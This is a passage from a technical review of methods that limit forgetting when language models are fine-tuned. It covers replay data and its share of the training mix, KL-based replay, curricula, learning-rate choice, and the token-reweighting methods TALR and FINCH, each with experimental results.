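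The benefit of replay depends on how rare the target data were in pretraining. When Kotha and Liang moved 75% of the target data into the earlier stage, replay no longer helped and sometimes did harm. In the Basque experiment, the improvement in loss shrank as the corpus grew, although the improvement in accuracy did not. Replay is therefore most likely to be worthwhile when the task was rare in pretraining and examples are scarce.

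Replaying general data adds computing time. If it makes up a share ρ of the training data and the model is to see the target data as often as before, training takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as long. A share of 10% adds about 11% to the training time, 50% doubles it and 75% quadruples it.

### Why the recommended shares differ

Bethune and colleagues recommend mixing in 1% general material, and Reynolds found 6% sufficient. But in an experiment on a company's internal documents, described in a later section, a model trained on a mixture with 30% chat data kept most but not all of its ability to follow instructions. Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments defined forgetting differently.

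Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three instruction-following models on 9,600 short questions and answers about new facts, in each of two subject areas and without replay. MMLU fell by 0.4 points on average and IFEval by 44.9. For MMLU they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options, so it didn't have to write anything. For IFEval it did, and its typical reply shrank from 190 words to 20. A trainer who watched only MMLU would have concluded that these models needed no replay at all. Loss on web text could miss the same damage, because little web text consists of someone carrying out instructions. (One of the three models was Qwen3-4B, which did lose heavily on MMLU in the invented-author experiment, so the training data and settings matter too.)

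The starting models also differ. The 1% rule comes from models that had only been pretrained, on data the researchers still had. Most people who fine-tune start from a chat model whose training data are secret, so they have to replay substitute data.

The choice of replay text can matter more than its share of the mix. When Shi and colleagues used equal numbers of target and replay examples, scores on five general tests fell by an average of 9.2 points with one kind of replay text and 2.4 points with another. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for factual knowledge. At the same replay share, material that covered a wider range of facts led to less forgetting.

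A reported share of replay can refer to examples, answer tokens or weight in the loss, and these can differ widely for the same recipe. In the *InstructReplay* experiments, half of the examples were replay, but replay made up about 92% of the answer tokens because its answers averaged about 340 tokens and the target answers about 30. Shi and colleagues also averaged the loss within each answer and multiplied the replay part by 0.25, so replay had 20% of the total weight.

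The last difference is whether replay adds to the target data or replaces some of it. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) held the total number of training tokens fixed, so each replay token displaced a target token. They trained models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on legal or German text, with fixed replay shares such as 10, 17 and 32%. Larger shares reduced forgetting but left the models worse at the target text. The models may have done worse because they saw less target text, because old and new abilities conflict, or both. Reynolds never displaced any maths, so that experiment could not show any harm from displacing target data.

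### Using curvature to choose a share

A trainer can get a rough idea of the right share before running a sweep. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, measured how large a step a model can take on a given mixture before its loss on some other text starts to rise. For a plain gradient step, the expansion given earlier for the change in the old loss provides an estimate. Setting that change to zero and solving for the learning rate gives

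critical learning rate ≈ 2 (g_old · g_mix) / (g_mix · H g_mix)

where g_mix is the gradient of the loss on the mixture. If the mixture is almost all maths, g_mix may have little in common with g_old, and even a tiny step damages the old ability. Adding general text brings the two gradients closer together and usually allows a larger step.

Kalra and colleagues avoid computing the curvature H by finding the critical rate through trial and error. They work out the direction of the next update, try a step and check the old loss. They double or halve the step until one size raises the old loss and another doesn't, then search between the two. This usually takes five or six passes through the model and leaves the weights unchanged.

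They applied the method to the open model OLMo-2 7B, using mixtures of its original pretraining text and maths. When the mixture was mostly maths, the pretraining loss was about ten times as sensitive to an update as the losses on the other tasks they tested. It became less sensitive as the share of pretraining text rose, and near 100% the losses on maths and MMLU were more sensitive. The sensitivities were equal at a share of about 70%, which allowed the largest update without harming any of the tasks.

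They then trained the model for one billion tokens with different shares of pretraining text and different learning rates. Scores on GSM8K, which contains school maths word problems, were highest with little pretraining text and a high learning rate, but these settings lowered MMLU scores. The best compromise was about 60% pretraining text and a learning rate of 0.00003. This share is close to the predicted 70% and to the roughly 50% that OLMo-2's developers chose for a later stage of its training.

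The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from a single comparison on one model. The measure also describes only the first step of training, and the best share can change as the model learns. The 60% share is far above the 1% rule partly because Kalra and colleagues were looking for a mixture that allows fast learning without harming any of several tasks, which is a stricter goal than keeping one average loss low.

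### Letting the share change during training

With a fixed share of general text, the model trains on as much replay at the start, when it has forgotten nothing, as it does later. Thede and colleagues instead let the share vary with how much the model has forgotten. At each step, their method takes twice as many passages as the training batch needs, half from the target corpus and half from general text. It scores each passage by how far the model's current loss exceeds a reference loss, and trains on the highest-scoring half.

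For general text, the reference is the parent's loss, so the score measures forgetting. For target text, it is the loss of a specialist, a copy of the parent trained on the target corpus without replay, so the score measures how much the model still has to learn. Suppose a legal passage has a loss of 2.0 under the current model and 1.5 under the specialist. A news article's loss has risen from 2.2 under the parent to 2.3 under the current model. The passage scores 0.5 and the article 0.1, so the passage is selected. If the model later learns the passage and forgets more of the article, the order reverses.

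On legal text, a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained this way learned as much as one trained with a fixed 10% replay share, but its loss on general text rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125. Its scores on general tests fell by an average of 4.9 points instead of 6.7. On German text, the method settled on an overall replay share of 24% and replayed more text from the subjects the model was forgetting fastest.

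The method avoids having to try different shares of general material, but it requires training the specialist fully first and then running extra passes to score the passages. Its lead on general tests was smaller for Qwen3.5 models, whose pretraining data are not public. Thede and colleagues had to substitute Nemotron's data, and they suspect that loss on those data indicated less reliably what Qwen3.5 was forgetting.

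### Showing the target data during pretraining

Someone who also controls pretraining can mix some of the target data into the general text from the start. Kotha and Liang compared replay alone with replay plus early target data, using one continuous learning-rate schedule for both stages. For instruction following, data efficiency was 2.06 with replay alone and 4.80 with early target data added. For maths, the figures were 1.85 and 2.49. For code, replay alone gave 1.53, and adding early target data did not improve it.

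The continuous schedule by itself was 2.8 times as data-efficient as ordinary fine-tuning for instruction following, 6.4 times for maths and 9.9 times for code. Ordinary fine-tuning starts after the learning rate has fallen and raises it again. Kotha and Liang therefore ask developers to release checkpoints from before the final fall in the learning rate, so that others can fine-tune from them.

Early exposure may also make the target ability last longer. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer teaches a model a skill and a customer then fine-tunes it on something else. They pretrained 135-million-parameter models on ten billion tokens of web text, trained them on music data until the loss on unseen music data stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. For some models, they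 also included part of the music data in pretraining, without repeating any of it.

Right after the music training, when a developer would normally test and release the model, music loss was almost the same with and without early exposure. After the chemistry training, the models with more early exposure had kept more of what they had learned about music.

In another set of runs, Feng and colleagues trained every model on the music data exactly once, but varied how much of it came during pretraining. Leaving all of it for the later stage gave the best music loss immediately afterwards, but moving some into pretraining gave the best music loss after the models were trained on chemistry. Early exposure also helped in three other sequences of tasks and in models with one billion parameters.

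They explain the result with a simplified network that can be analysed exactly. Without early exposure, the network learns the new skill by changing features that other tasks also use, and later training on those tasks overwrites the changes. With early exposure, it forms some features that only the new skill uses, which the later training doesn't change. Early exposure therefore leads the network to store part of the skill in a spare weight, like b in the earlier example.

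Replay remained useful alongside early exposure. Mixing 1% web text into the music training protected the skill further in the small models. This effect was weaker at one billion parameters, though replay still helped preserve general performance.

A very small target corpus can lead to overfitting when it is mixed into pretraining, because even a small share of the run repeats it many times. One per cent of a 200-billion-token pretraining run is two billion tokens, which would take 200 passes through a target corpus of ten million tokens. In Kotha and Liang's experiments with a continuous schedule, models began to overfit after about 32 passes. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by using the target data no more than once in pretraining.

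### How to sweep the replay share

Most people cannot change how their model was pretrained, so their main choice about data is what share of general material to mix in. The evidence does not support one share for every model, and the reliable way to choose is to train with several and compare the results.

The trainer should first decide whether to measure the share of general material in tokens or in examples. Tokens are usually better when the general and target answers differ in length. The trainer should then decide whether to add the general material to the target data or replace some of the target data with it. If target examples are scarce, it makes sense to keep them all and accept the longer training.

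Replay shares of 0, 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50% cover most of the published recommendations. If the replay data is added to the target data rather than replacing some of it, these six runs take about as much compute as 7.5 runs without replay. The best share can depend on the learning rate, as it did for OLMo-2, so each share needs runs at two or three learning rates. With three, the sweep has 18 runs and takes about as much compute as 22.5 runs without replay.

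Testing shares on smaller models can reduce the computation needed. Bethune and colleagues fitted their formula to models of up to 334 million parameters and corpora of up to three million tokens, and predicted the general-text loss of larger models on larger corpora with an average error of 0.83%. One of the small runs took less than 30 minutes on four GPUs, and the largest model needed up to seven hours on eight. But the best share is harder to predict than the loss, and *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) warns that it may change with the model size, the training budget or the repetition of data. It is safer to use small models to narrow the range, then try two or three shares at full size.

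Every run needs the same tests of the target task and of the abilities on the trainer's list. At least one test should cover an ability that the replay material does not practise, because otherwise the sweep repeats the main weakness of the NLI experiment. The trainer then plots each checkpoint with its target score on one axis and its retention score on the other, and discards any checkpoint that another one beats on both. The remaining checkpoints form the frontier. Here is an invented example with one checkpoint per share:

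| Replay share | Target score | General score | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent model | 50 | 76 | – |
| 0% | 80 | 52 | No, 1% is better on both |
| 1% | 82 | 64 | Yes |
| 5% | 81 | 71 | Yes |
| 10% | 79 | 70 | No, 5% is better on both |
| 25% | 78 | 74 | Yes |
| 50% | 71 | 75 | Yes |

The choice depends on how much general performance the product needs, which the trainer should decide before seeing the results. If the general score must be at least 70, the 5% share is best. If it must be at least 73, 25% is best, though the target-task score is three points lower. Going to 50% would lower the target score by seven more points and raise the general score by only one. The gap between 5% and 10% is small enough to be noise, so it is worth repeating those two runs with different random seeds before ruling out 10%.

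An average across abilities can hide the loss that matters most, so the trainer should draw the same plot for each essential ability. If an ability stays below its minimum even at a 50% share, the trainer probably needs to change the replay material or the training method rather than increase the share further.

Trainers can sometimes combine runs with different mixtures instead of choosing one. *EVE* (2026), a paper on a language model for Earth science, fine-tuned the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2 on several mixtures. More Earth-science data improved the model's scores in that field but weakened its tool use and structured reasoning. *EVE* then averaged the weights of ten runs with different mixtures, and this combination of replay and averaging gave a better trade-off than the alternatives it tried, including LoRA.

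The winning model in a sweep tends to look better than it is, because the highest of 18 noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. The trainer should therefore test both the chosen model and its parent again, on questions that weren't used to make the choice.

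## Choosing what to mix in, and when mixing is not enough

A sweep can find how much replay material to mix in, but the trainer must first choose the material. The candidates are the parent model's original training text, a public substitute for it, instruction and chat data, factual questions and answers, and text generated by the parent. These protect different abilities, and some can make forgetting worse.

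### Original text and its substitutes

The model's original training text is the natural first choice, and a small amount can be enough. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a reasoning model that had been trained many times on the same solutions. After further training, it lost 13.1 points more than a comparison model. When its earlier training text made up 6.25% of each batch, this gap fell to 1.1 points. The further training was gentle, and harsher training might need a larger share of earlier text.

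Nvidia released the training data for Nemotron 3 Super, so *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) could mix some of the model's original chat data with new text the model generated. The report notes that a trainer can generate text that targets particular abilities, such as chat or reasoning.

For most models, the trainer needs a substitute for the model's original training data. Kotha and Liang used SlimPajama, a public collection of pretraining text, in their Basque experiment, and the public chat collections UltraChat and OpenHermes for web navigation. These substitutes improved performance on the target task, but the experiments did not measure how well they protected other abilities. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede and colleagues did measure this, using Nemotron's data in place of Qwen3.5's. The substitute still reduced forgetting substantially, but it protected reasoning-heavy abilities less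 well.

### Text sampled from the parent

Marek and colleagues generate the replay text with the parent model, so they don't need its training data. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate its training text, so text sampled from the model should resemble that text. But a chat model normally responds to a user's question, and nobody has a list of questions that covers everything it learned. So they gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, only the special token that marks the start of a text and let it continue. The first three samples began as a report of a clinical trial, an essay on the history of Cinderella and a Python program.

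The trainer freezes a copy of the parent and samples texts from it, drawing each token with the probability that the parent gives it. Training then minimises

L_total = L_downstream + λ L_replay

L_downstream is the ordinary SFT loss on the target data, L_replay is a loss on the sampled texts, and λ weights the replay loss. Setting λ = 0 gives fine-tuning without replay. Marek and colleagues used λ = 10 when they wanted as little forgetting as possible.

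They compared two versions of L_replay: the usual next-token loss and the KL divergence of the model from the frozen parent.

Suppose that at some point in a text the parent gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%. When fine-tuning begins, the model gives the same probabilities, so the KL loss and its gradient are both zero. The next-token loss still raises the model's internal score for "yes" with a gradient of size 0.1 if the sampled token is "yes", and lowers it with a gradient of size 0.9 if the token is "no". Since "yes" is sampled nine times as often, these gradients cancel on average. The two losses therefore have the same average gradient on text that the parent generated, but the next-token gradient is noisier.

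The pushes no longer cancel when the parent didn't write the text. Suppose the parent gives "no" a 90% probability at this point, but "no" follows only half the time in a public substitute. Next-token training then pulls the model towards 50%. The KL loss still pulls it towards 90%, because its target is the parent's probability regardless of who wrote the text.

Marek and colleagues saw this difference when they fine-tuned the Llama model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on MMLU and two other tests of science and general knowledge. Meta hasn't released Llama's pretraining text, so the researchers substituted the pretraining text of another model, OLMo 3. With the KL loss, both the substitute text and the parent's own samples almost eliminated forgetting, but next-token training on the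 substitute text caused more forgetting than using no replay. The researchers suggest this happened because the model had to learn another new kind of text in addition to Verilog.

Next-token training did better when the text matched the parent model. In the experiment with the 205-million-parameter model mentioned at the start, the model forgot least with KL replay, whether the replay used real pretraining text or the model's own samples. Next-token replay was only slightly worse. LoRA without replay learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning, but all the methods used a learning rate of 0.00001, which may not have suited LoRA.

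The KL loss takes more compute because the frozen parent has to process the replay text too. Marek and colleagues limited the extra compute by making each replay batch a quarter the size of the target batch.

Replay can also save time by allowing a higher learning rate. Marek and colleagues pretrained six-million-parameter models on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish until each reached the same Spanish loss. Without replay, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but halving an already low rate doubled the number of steps and didn't reduce forgetting further. When they mixed English text into each batch, models trained at a high rate reached the same Spanish loss much sooner, with little forgetting. The experiment used plain next-token training on the mixture, so it needed no second model.

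### Instructions answered by the parent

Text sampled from a start token contains few conversations, so it may not protect a chat model's ability to follow instructions. The Verilog experiment could not have detected such a loss, because it tested only knowledge. Shi and colleagues tested both knowledge and instruction following in the fact-learning experiments described earlier. The table gives the average change in points for each kind of replay. BBH contains hard reasoning problems, MATH-500 contains maths problems, and HumanEval+ tests programming.

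| Replay material | Replay loss | IFEval | MATH-500 | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval+ | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −44.9 | −28.0 | −36.0 | −0.4 | −30.5 | 28.1 |
| The target answers themselves | KL | −43.3 | −12.7 | −23.7 | +0.1 | −21.4 | 20.6 |
| Text sampled from a start token | KL | −14.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −0.8 | −15.9 | 9.2 |
| Instructions, public data set's answers | Next token | −7.4 | −4.3 | −6.7 | −5.3 | −10.9 | 7.5 |
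| Instructions, parent's answers | Next token | −4.0 | −0.3 | +0.8 | −0.9 | −5.7 | 3.1 |
| Instructions, parent's answers | KL | −2.6 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.3 | −1.0 | 2.4 |

The last column counts only losses, so a gain in one model does not offset a loss in another. The models learned about the same number of new facts with every kind of replay.

Start-token text prevented about two thirds of the drop on IFEval and half of the drop in programming. Instructions answered by the parent prevented nearly all of both drops. With the same instructions and next-token loss, the data set's answers caused more than twice as much forgetting as the parent's. They were especially harmful to SmolLM3, one of the three models, which lost 18.2 points on MMLU in one subject area and 12.3 in the other. This agrees with the Verilog result and with an experiment in a later section, where chat data sampled from the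 parent worked better than chat data from a larger model.

Short factual answers seem to protect little besides facts. In the second row, Shi and colleagues applied the KL loss to the new factual answers themselves, and the models still lost 43 points on IFEval. That run constrained only about a tenth as many tokens as the other KL runs, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But a corpus of one-sentence answers doesn't train a model to write a letter or work through a proof. Factual questions make more sense as replay when tests show that a model is losing factual knowledge, and these models lost very little.

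Preparing the best replay material took little work. Shi and colleagues collected 9,600 prompts, split equally among instruction following, academic tasks, maths, code and translation. Each parent model answered every prompt once, in at most 512 tokens. A trainer can reuse these answers for any later fine-tuning of the same parent. Training on the biomedical facts then took at most 2.2 GPU-hours per model.

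More weight on replay wasn't always better. Raising the replay weight λ from 0.25 to 4 reduced Qwen3-4B's average forgetting from 1.4 to only 1.2 points, and the model learned a quarter less.

### Ordering knowledge and tasks

The order of the examples may also matter. In *Balancing Knowledge Breadth and Task Depth for Effective Domain Adaptation Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 10,000 general and 10,000 medical instructions. They ordered the examples from general to specialised knowledge and, within each topic, from simple to demanding tasks.

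To arrange the knowledge, Zhang and colleagues use a small model to convert every example into a list of numbers, so that examples with similar meanings lie close together. A clustering program sorts the examples into 100 groups, and the groups closest to the centre of the general data come first. To arrange the tasks, they use Qwen3-8B to label each medical example with a level from Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from education research that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. The model's labels matched those of human experts on 70% of 120 examples when it used all six levels, and on 91% when the levels were merged into three: recalling and understanding, applying, and analysing or creating.

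The share of medical examples then grows during training. After the model has trained on a fraction p of the general examples, the expected number of medical examples added per general example is 2pᵏ. With k = 2, this number is 0.5 halfway through and 2 at the end.

They compared this curriculum with several other orders. PDPC sorts examples by how differently a weak and a strong model predict them. DMT trains on the medical data first and then on general data with a little medical data mixed in. These are the average accuracies:

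| Training order | Qwen3-8B, medical | Qwen3-8B, general | Llama 3.1 8B, medical | Llama 3.1 8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 55.1 | 60.5 | 38.2 | 33.0 |
| Shuffled | 60.9 | 68.8 | 53.5 | 57.6 |
| PDPC | 62.4 | 72.9 | 53.4 | 58.9 |
| DMT | 55.0 | 62.4 | 52.7 | 58.3 |
| Curriculum reversed | 60.2 | 65.4 | 51.6 | 56.9 |
| Without knowledge order | 60.3 | 71.1 | 54.2 | 57.1 |
| Without task order | 62.2 | 68.6 | 54.0 | 58.3 |
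| Full curriculum | 64.9 | 72.9 | 54.9 | 58.6 |

The full curriculum gave the best medical scores, but PDPC matched it on general tests. All the fine-tuned models beat their original models on the general tests, perhaps because the original models often failed to answer in the expected format, so the table provides little evidence about forgetting.

In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the general data first and the medical data afterwards. Its general score reached 74.6, then fell to 67.7. Under the curriculum, the general score was 73.4 halfway through and 72.9 at the end, and the final medical score was about the same as with two-stage training. The shuffled mixture ended with a general score of 68.8, only 1.1 points above two-stage training, so mixing without a good order helped little here.

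The contribution of each part of the curriculum is less clear. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the knowledge order mainly protects general ability and the task order mainly builds medical skill. Their results for Llama and the smaller Qwen models fit this, but those for Qwen3-8B do not. Removing the task order lowered that model's score on the general tests by 4.3 points, while removing the knowledge order lowered it by only 1.8.

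Labelling 10,000 examples took about three hours on one GPU, compared with 13 hours for a training run. That is a modest amount of extra time for someone who has already chosen the data, but the gain over PDPC was only 1.5 to 2.5 points on the medical tests.

### When the model has no room left

Even ideal replay cannot preserve everything if the model is too full to hold both old and new material. Transformer language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. To see what happens near that limit, Marek and colleagues pretrained two six-million-parameter models, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000 (about 100 billion tokens in total). They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a KL penalty to preserve their English.

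The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse at English. In the heavily trained model, every improvement in Spanish made English worse, and changing λ only changed how much worse. It behaved like the one-weight example from the first section. A model of the same size trained on both languages from the start also could not reach a low loss on both, so the order of training did not cause the trade-off.

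In further runs, strong KL penalties kept small or heavily trained models from reaching the target Spanish loss, even after 100 passes through the data. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. But when Marek and colleagues fine-tuned models of various sizes on maths, replay reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did.

A rough calculation suggests that lack of capacity rarely explains the damage from fine-tuning on a small corpus. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with four billion parameters can store eight billion bits. The target answers in one of Shi and colleagues' corpora contain about 360,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 130,000, each token carries at most about 17 bits, so the answers contain at most about six million bits, less than 0.1% of the model's capacity. Lack of capacity is a more plausible explanation when a small model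 has to learn a whole new language.

Long pretraining may also make a model more fragile. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterward it scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on science questions. OLMo models with seven billion parameters showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens.

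Springer and colleagues looked for the cause in models of 15 to 90 million parameters. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, models with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict web text. The same happened when they fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate. At some point, this growing sensitivity outweighs the benefit of further pretraining. A lower learning rate can delay that point, but the model may then learn the new task less well.

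Random noise contains nothing for a model to store, so lack of room for new material cannot be the direct cause of that damage. The two explanations may still be related, since a model that already relies on all its weights is more easily harmed by a change to any of them.

Later work supports the finding but disputes the cause. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can also make OLMo models less stable when fine-tuned on school maths. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the problem to the falling learning rate late in pretraining, which leaves the loss curving more sharply around the final weights. Consistent with this, Marek and colleagues found that among models pretrained to the same loss, those pretrained with a higher learning rate forgot less.

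*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) repeated the OLMo-1B experiment with replay, using a fixed share of pretraining text in the fine-tuning data. The models still learned to follow instructions well, and long pretraining did less harm. Switching gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss also worked. Some of the damage therefore comes from how people fine-tune these models, and they can avoid it without starting from a different pretrained model.

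### Does replay protect abilities that it leaves out?

Most replay experiments share the main weakness of Reynolds's: they test only abilities that the replay material itself practises.

The two-weight example shows how replaying one old task might fail to protect other abilities. Suppose the parent has a third ability whose loss is 4b², which is lowest at b = 0. Fine-tuning on the new task alone ends at a = b = ½, where the third loss is 1. Replaying the old task as well shifts the whole change into b, so training ends at a = 0 and b = 1, where the old loss is 0 but the third loss is 4.

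In a real model, replay resists only weight changes that alter the model's output on the replay text. Shi and colleagues show that, near the parent model's weights, the KL loss acts as a quadratic penalty that can be zero in some directions. An ability that the replay text omits is protected only if the weight changes that would harm it also alter the model's output on that text.

Mixing in one kind of text can partly protect abilities that rely on another. Start-token text lacks the chat format, but mixing it in still prevented two thirds of the loss in following instructions and more than three quarters of the loss on maths problems.

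But mixing several narrow tasks did not protect general abilities in one study. *Exploring Information Seeking Agent Consolidation* (2026) combined training data for several kinds of agents that search for information, then tested the models on maths and programming, which the mixture did not cover. The sum of the two test scores fell by 3.5 points for a model with 30 billion parameters and by 13.7 for one with four billion. With LoRA, the larger model's total fell by 20.7 points.

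A broad mixture can also fail to preserve some abilities. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven chat models on legal or medical instructions, with general instructions making up half of the 60,000 examples. After the legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored almost the same as before on general knowledge and instruction following, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. The Llama models' multilingual scores fell by as much as 29.4%. Gemma models refused more requests that left out some details, complying 54.9% less often.

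*CapTrack* found that removing the general half of the legal mixture increased forgetting for some abilities and reduced it for others. Training on general instructions alone caused about as much forgetting overall as the legal mixture. One possible reason, suggested by the Verilog experiment, is that general data written by other people or models is itself new material that moves the model away from its parent.

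A direct test would remove one category at a time from a good replay set and measure the ability that category covers. None of these studies did that. Shi and colleagues point out that their five tests overlap with their replay prompts, and that they did not test safety behaviour or the use of long documents.

For now, a trainer should assume that any ability missing from the replay material is at risk. If the product depends on such an ability, the trainer can use the parent model to generate examples of it and add them to the replay set. To protect refusals, for example, the trainer could add harmful requests paired with the parent's refusals, then test the fine-tuned model on different harmful requests.

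## Setting the learning rate and limiting which weights change

Trainers who have no suitable replay material, or who must limit the corpus to a single task, can still reduce forgetting by changing how the model trains. The learning rate is the easiest setting to change.

### Lowering the learning rate

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that high learning rates explain part of the severe forgetting in earlier studies, including the maths experiment by Huan and colleagues. Their main test was MedCalc, in which a model reads a short patient note and calculates a value such as a risk score. They trained on about 10,000 worked examples for 20 passes and kept the checkpoint with the best MedCalc score. They then measured general performance as the average score on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test, but left out HumanEval for Gemma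 because it did poorly on that test before fine-tuning. The low learning rate here is 0.000001 and the high rate is 0.000005.

| Model | MedCalc, low rate | MedCalc, high rate | General, low rate | General, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

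On average, the low learning rate preserved 31 points of general performance but reduced the MedCalc score by 2.4 points. The reduction was larger for the smallest model, at about five points.

No single learning rate suits every task, because a rate low enough for some is too low for others. When Lin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a programming model, on 395,000 maths problems, the best rate was 0.000005, and a rate ten times lower hindered learning. They also trained models to judge how well a product matches a shopper's search. A low rate worked best when the answers included reasoning, but a higher rate did about as well when the answers were only labels. They suggest this is because a label contains few tokens to which the model assigns a low probability, so it causes fewer large updates.

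Training at a low learning rate also takes longer. Gemma's best MedCalc score at the low rate came after about 12 passes over the data, so someone who stopped after three might wrongly conclude that the rate was too low to work.

Lin and colleagues derive an upper limit on forgetting for a given improvement Δ on the target task:

forgetting ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Here λ is the size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so the formula leaves room for some forgetting at any learning rate. (Replay can make a high rate safe, as the previous section described, but that option requires other data.)

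### Giving difficult tokens less weight

The constants k₁ and k₂ depend mainly on how strongly the model reacts to hard tokens, meaning those to which it gives a low probability. Lin and colleagues therefore designed token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), which multiplies each token's loss by

weight = p^(1/τ), but never less than 0.01

where p is the model's current probability for the correct token. To set τ, the method averages the loss within each answer and takes the median of these averages across the batch.

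Suppose τ is 0.5. An easy token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, and a hard token with a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.01. In ordinary SFT, the hard token pushes the model's internal score for the correct answer nine times as strongly as the easy one. With these weights, it pushes one ninth as strongly. As the model learns, the hard token becomes more probable and its weight rises. Adjusting τ is essential. With τ fixed at 1, Qwen3-4B never scored above 21.7% on MedCalc.

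At the high learning rate, TALR raised average general performance from 38.1 to 50.2 and lowered the MedCalc score by 1.7 points. But plain SFT at the low rate scored much higher on general tests, at 69.2, and less than one point lower on MedCalc. Adding TALR at the low rate raised general performance by 2.5 points and lowered the MedCalc score by 3.3. A trainer should therefore try a lower rate before adding TALR. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that no method they tested fully removes the trade-off.

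### Taking smaller steps when the loss is high

TALR has an obvious weakness when the hard tokens are the point of the training, as with the names and birthplaces of invented authors. Prashant and colleagues developed FINCH, which keeps every token at full weight and varies the learning rate instead. It rests on a limit for the forgetting caused by one step:

forgetting in one step ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L

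L is the loss on the current batch, η is the learning rate, and C₁ and C₂ are constants for the network. The derivation first shows that a small step can change the log-probability of an old answer only in proportion to how far the weights move. In plain gradient descent, that distance is the learning rate times the size of the gradient. The gradient depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, and its size is at most proportional to √L. For small steps the first term dominates, so Prashant and colleagues hold η√L constant by setting

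η = base rate / √(recent average loss), up to a maximum of 0.00005

Each new batch has a weight of 10% in the recent average, which stops the rate from changing sharply between batches. With a base rate of 0.00001, a loss of 4 gives a rate of 0.000005, a loss of 1 gives 0.00001, and a loss of 0.04 gives the maximum. An ordinary schedule does almost the opposite, since its rate peaks after a short warm-up and then declines.

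They tested FINCH on three tasks: the invented-author questions, chemistry questions, and following instructions in Galician, a language spoken in north-western Spain. The Galician score is how often a judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's Galician to the parent's, so the parent scores 50. The general columns give the average change on IFEval, MMLU and two tests of common sense. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

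| Method | Authors | General | Chemistry | General | Galician | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent model | 53.5 | – | 29.2 | – | 50.0 | – |
| Plain SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | 62.5 | −10.9 | 89.0 | −14.3 |
| SFT, low rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 56.7 | +0.6 | 77.5 | −0.7 |
| TALR | 62.5 | −2.5 | 48.3 | +0.1 | 77.5 | −0.9 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 51.7 | −2.1 | 90.5 | −13.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 65.0 | −1.6 | 90.0 | −2.4 |

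FINCH learned about as much as plain SFT and forgot far less, including on Llama-3-8B. Across the six combinations of model and task, it reduced total forgetting by 93%, with gains in two combinations offsetting some of the losses in the other four. Counting only the losses, the reduction was 91%.

Methods that suppress hard tokens did badly on the author questions. Both models learned less and forgot more with TALR than with low-rate SFT. Another method, which ignores hard tokens altogether, left Qwen3-4B at 53.8%, almost exactly where it started.

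After the author training, Qwen3-4B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 2.6 points with FINCH and 13.9 with plain SFT. The training also made the model's stated confidence a less reliable sign of whether it was right, and FINCH prevented only about two fifths of that decline.

The poor results for low-rate SFT seem to contradict Lin and colleagues. One likely reason is that Prashant and colleagues allowed at most five passes through the data, while Lin and colleagues allowed 20. Another is the task, since a model can't infer an invented author's birthplace from what it already knows. Neither group tested whether more passes would close the gap.

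The theory behind FINCH also doesn't fully match the experiments, because it assumes plain gradient descent and the experiments used AdamW, a common training method that rescales the gradient. With AdamW, how far the weights move depends much less on the size of the gradient, so the √L in the formula loses much of its justification and the case for FINCH rests on its experimental results.

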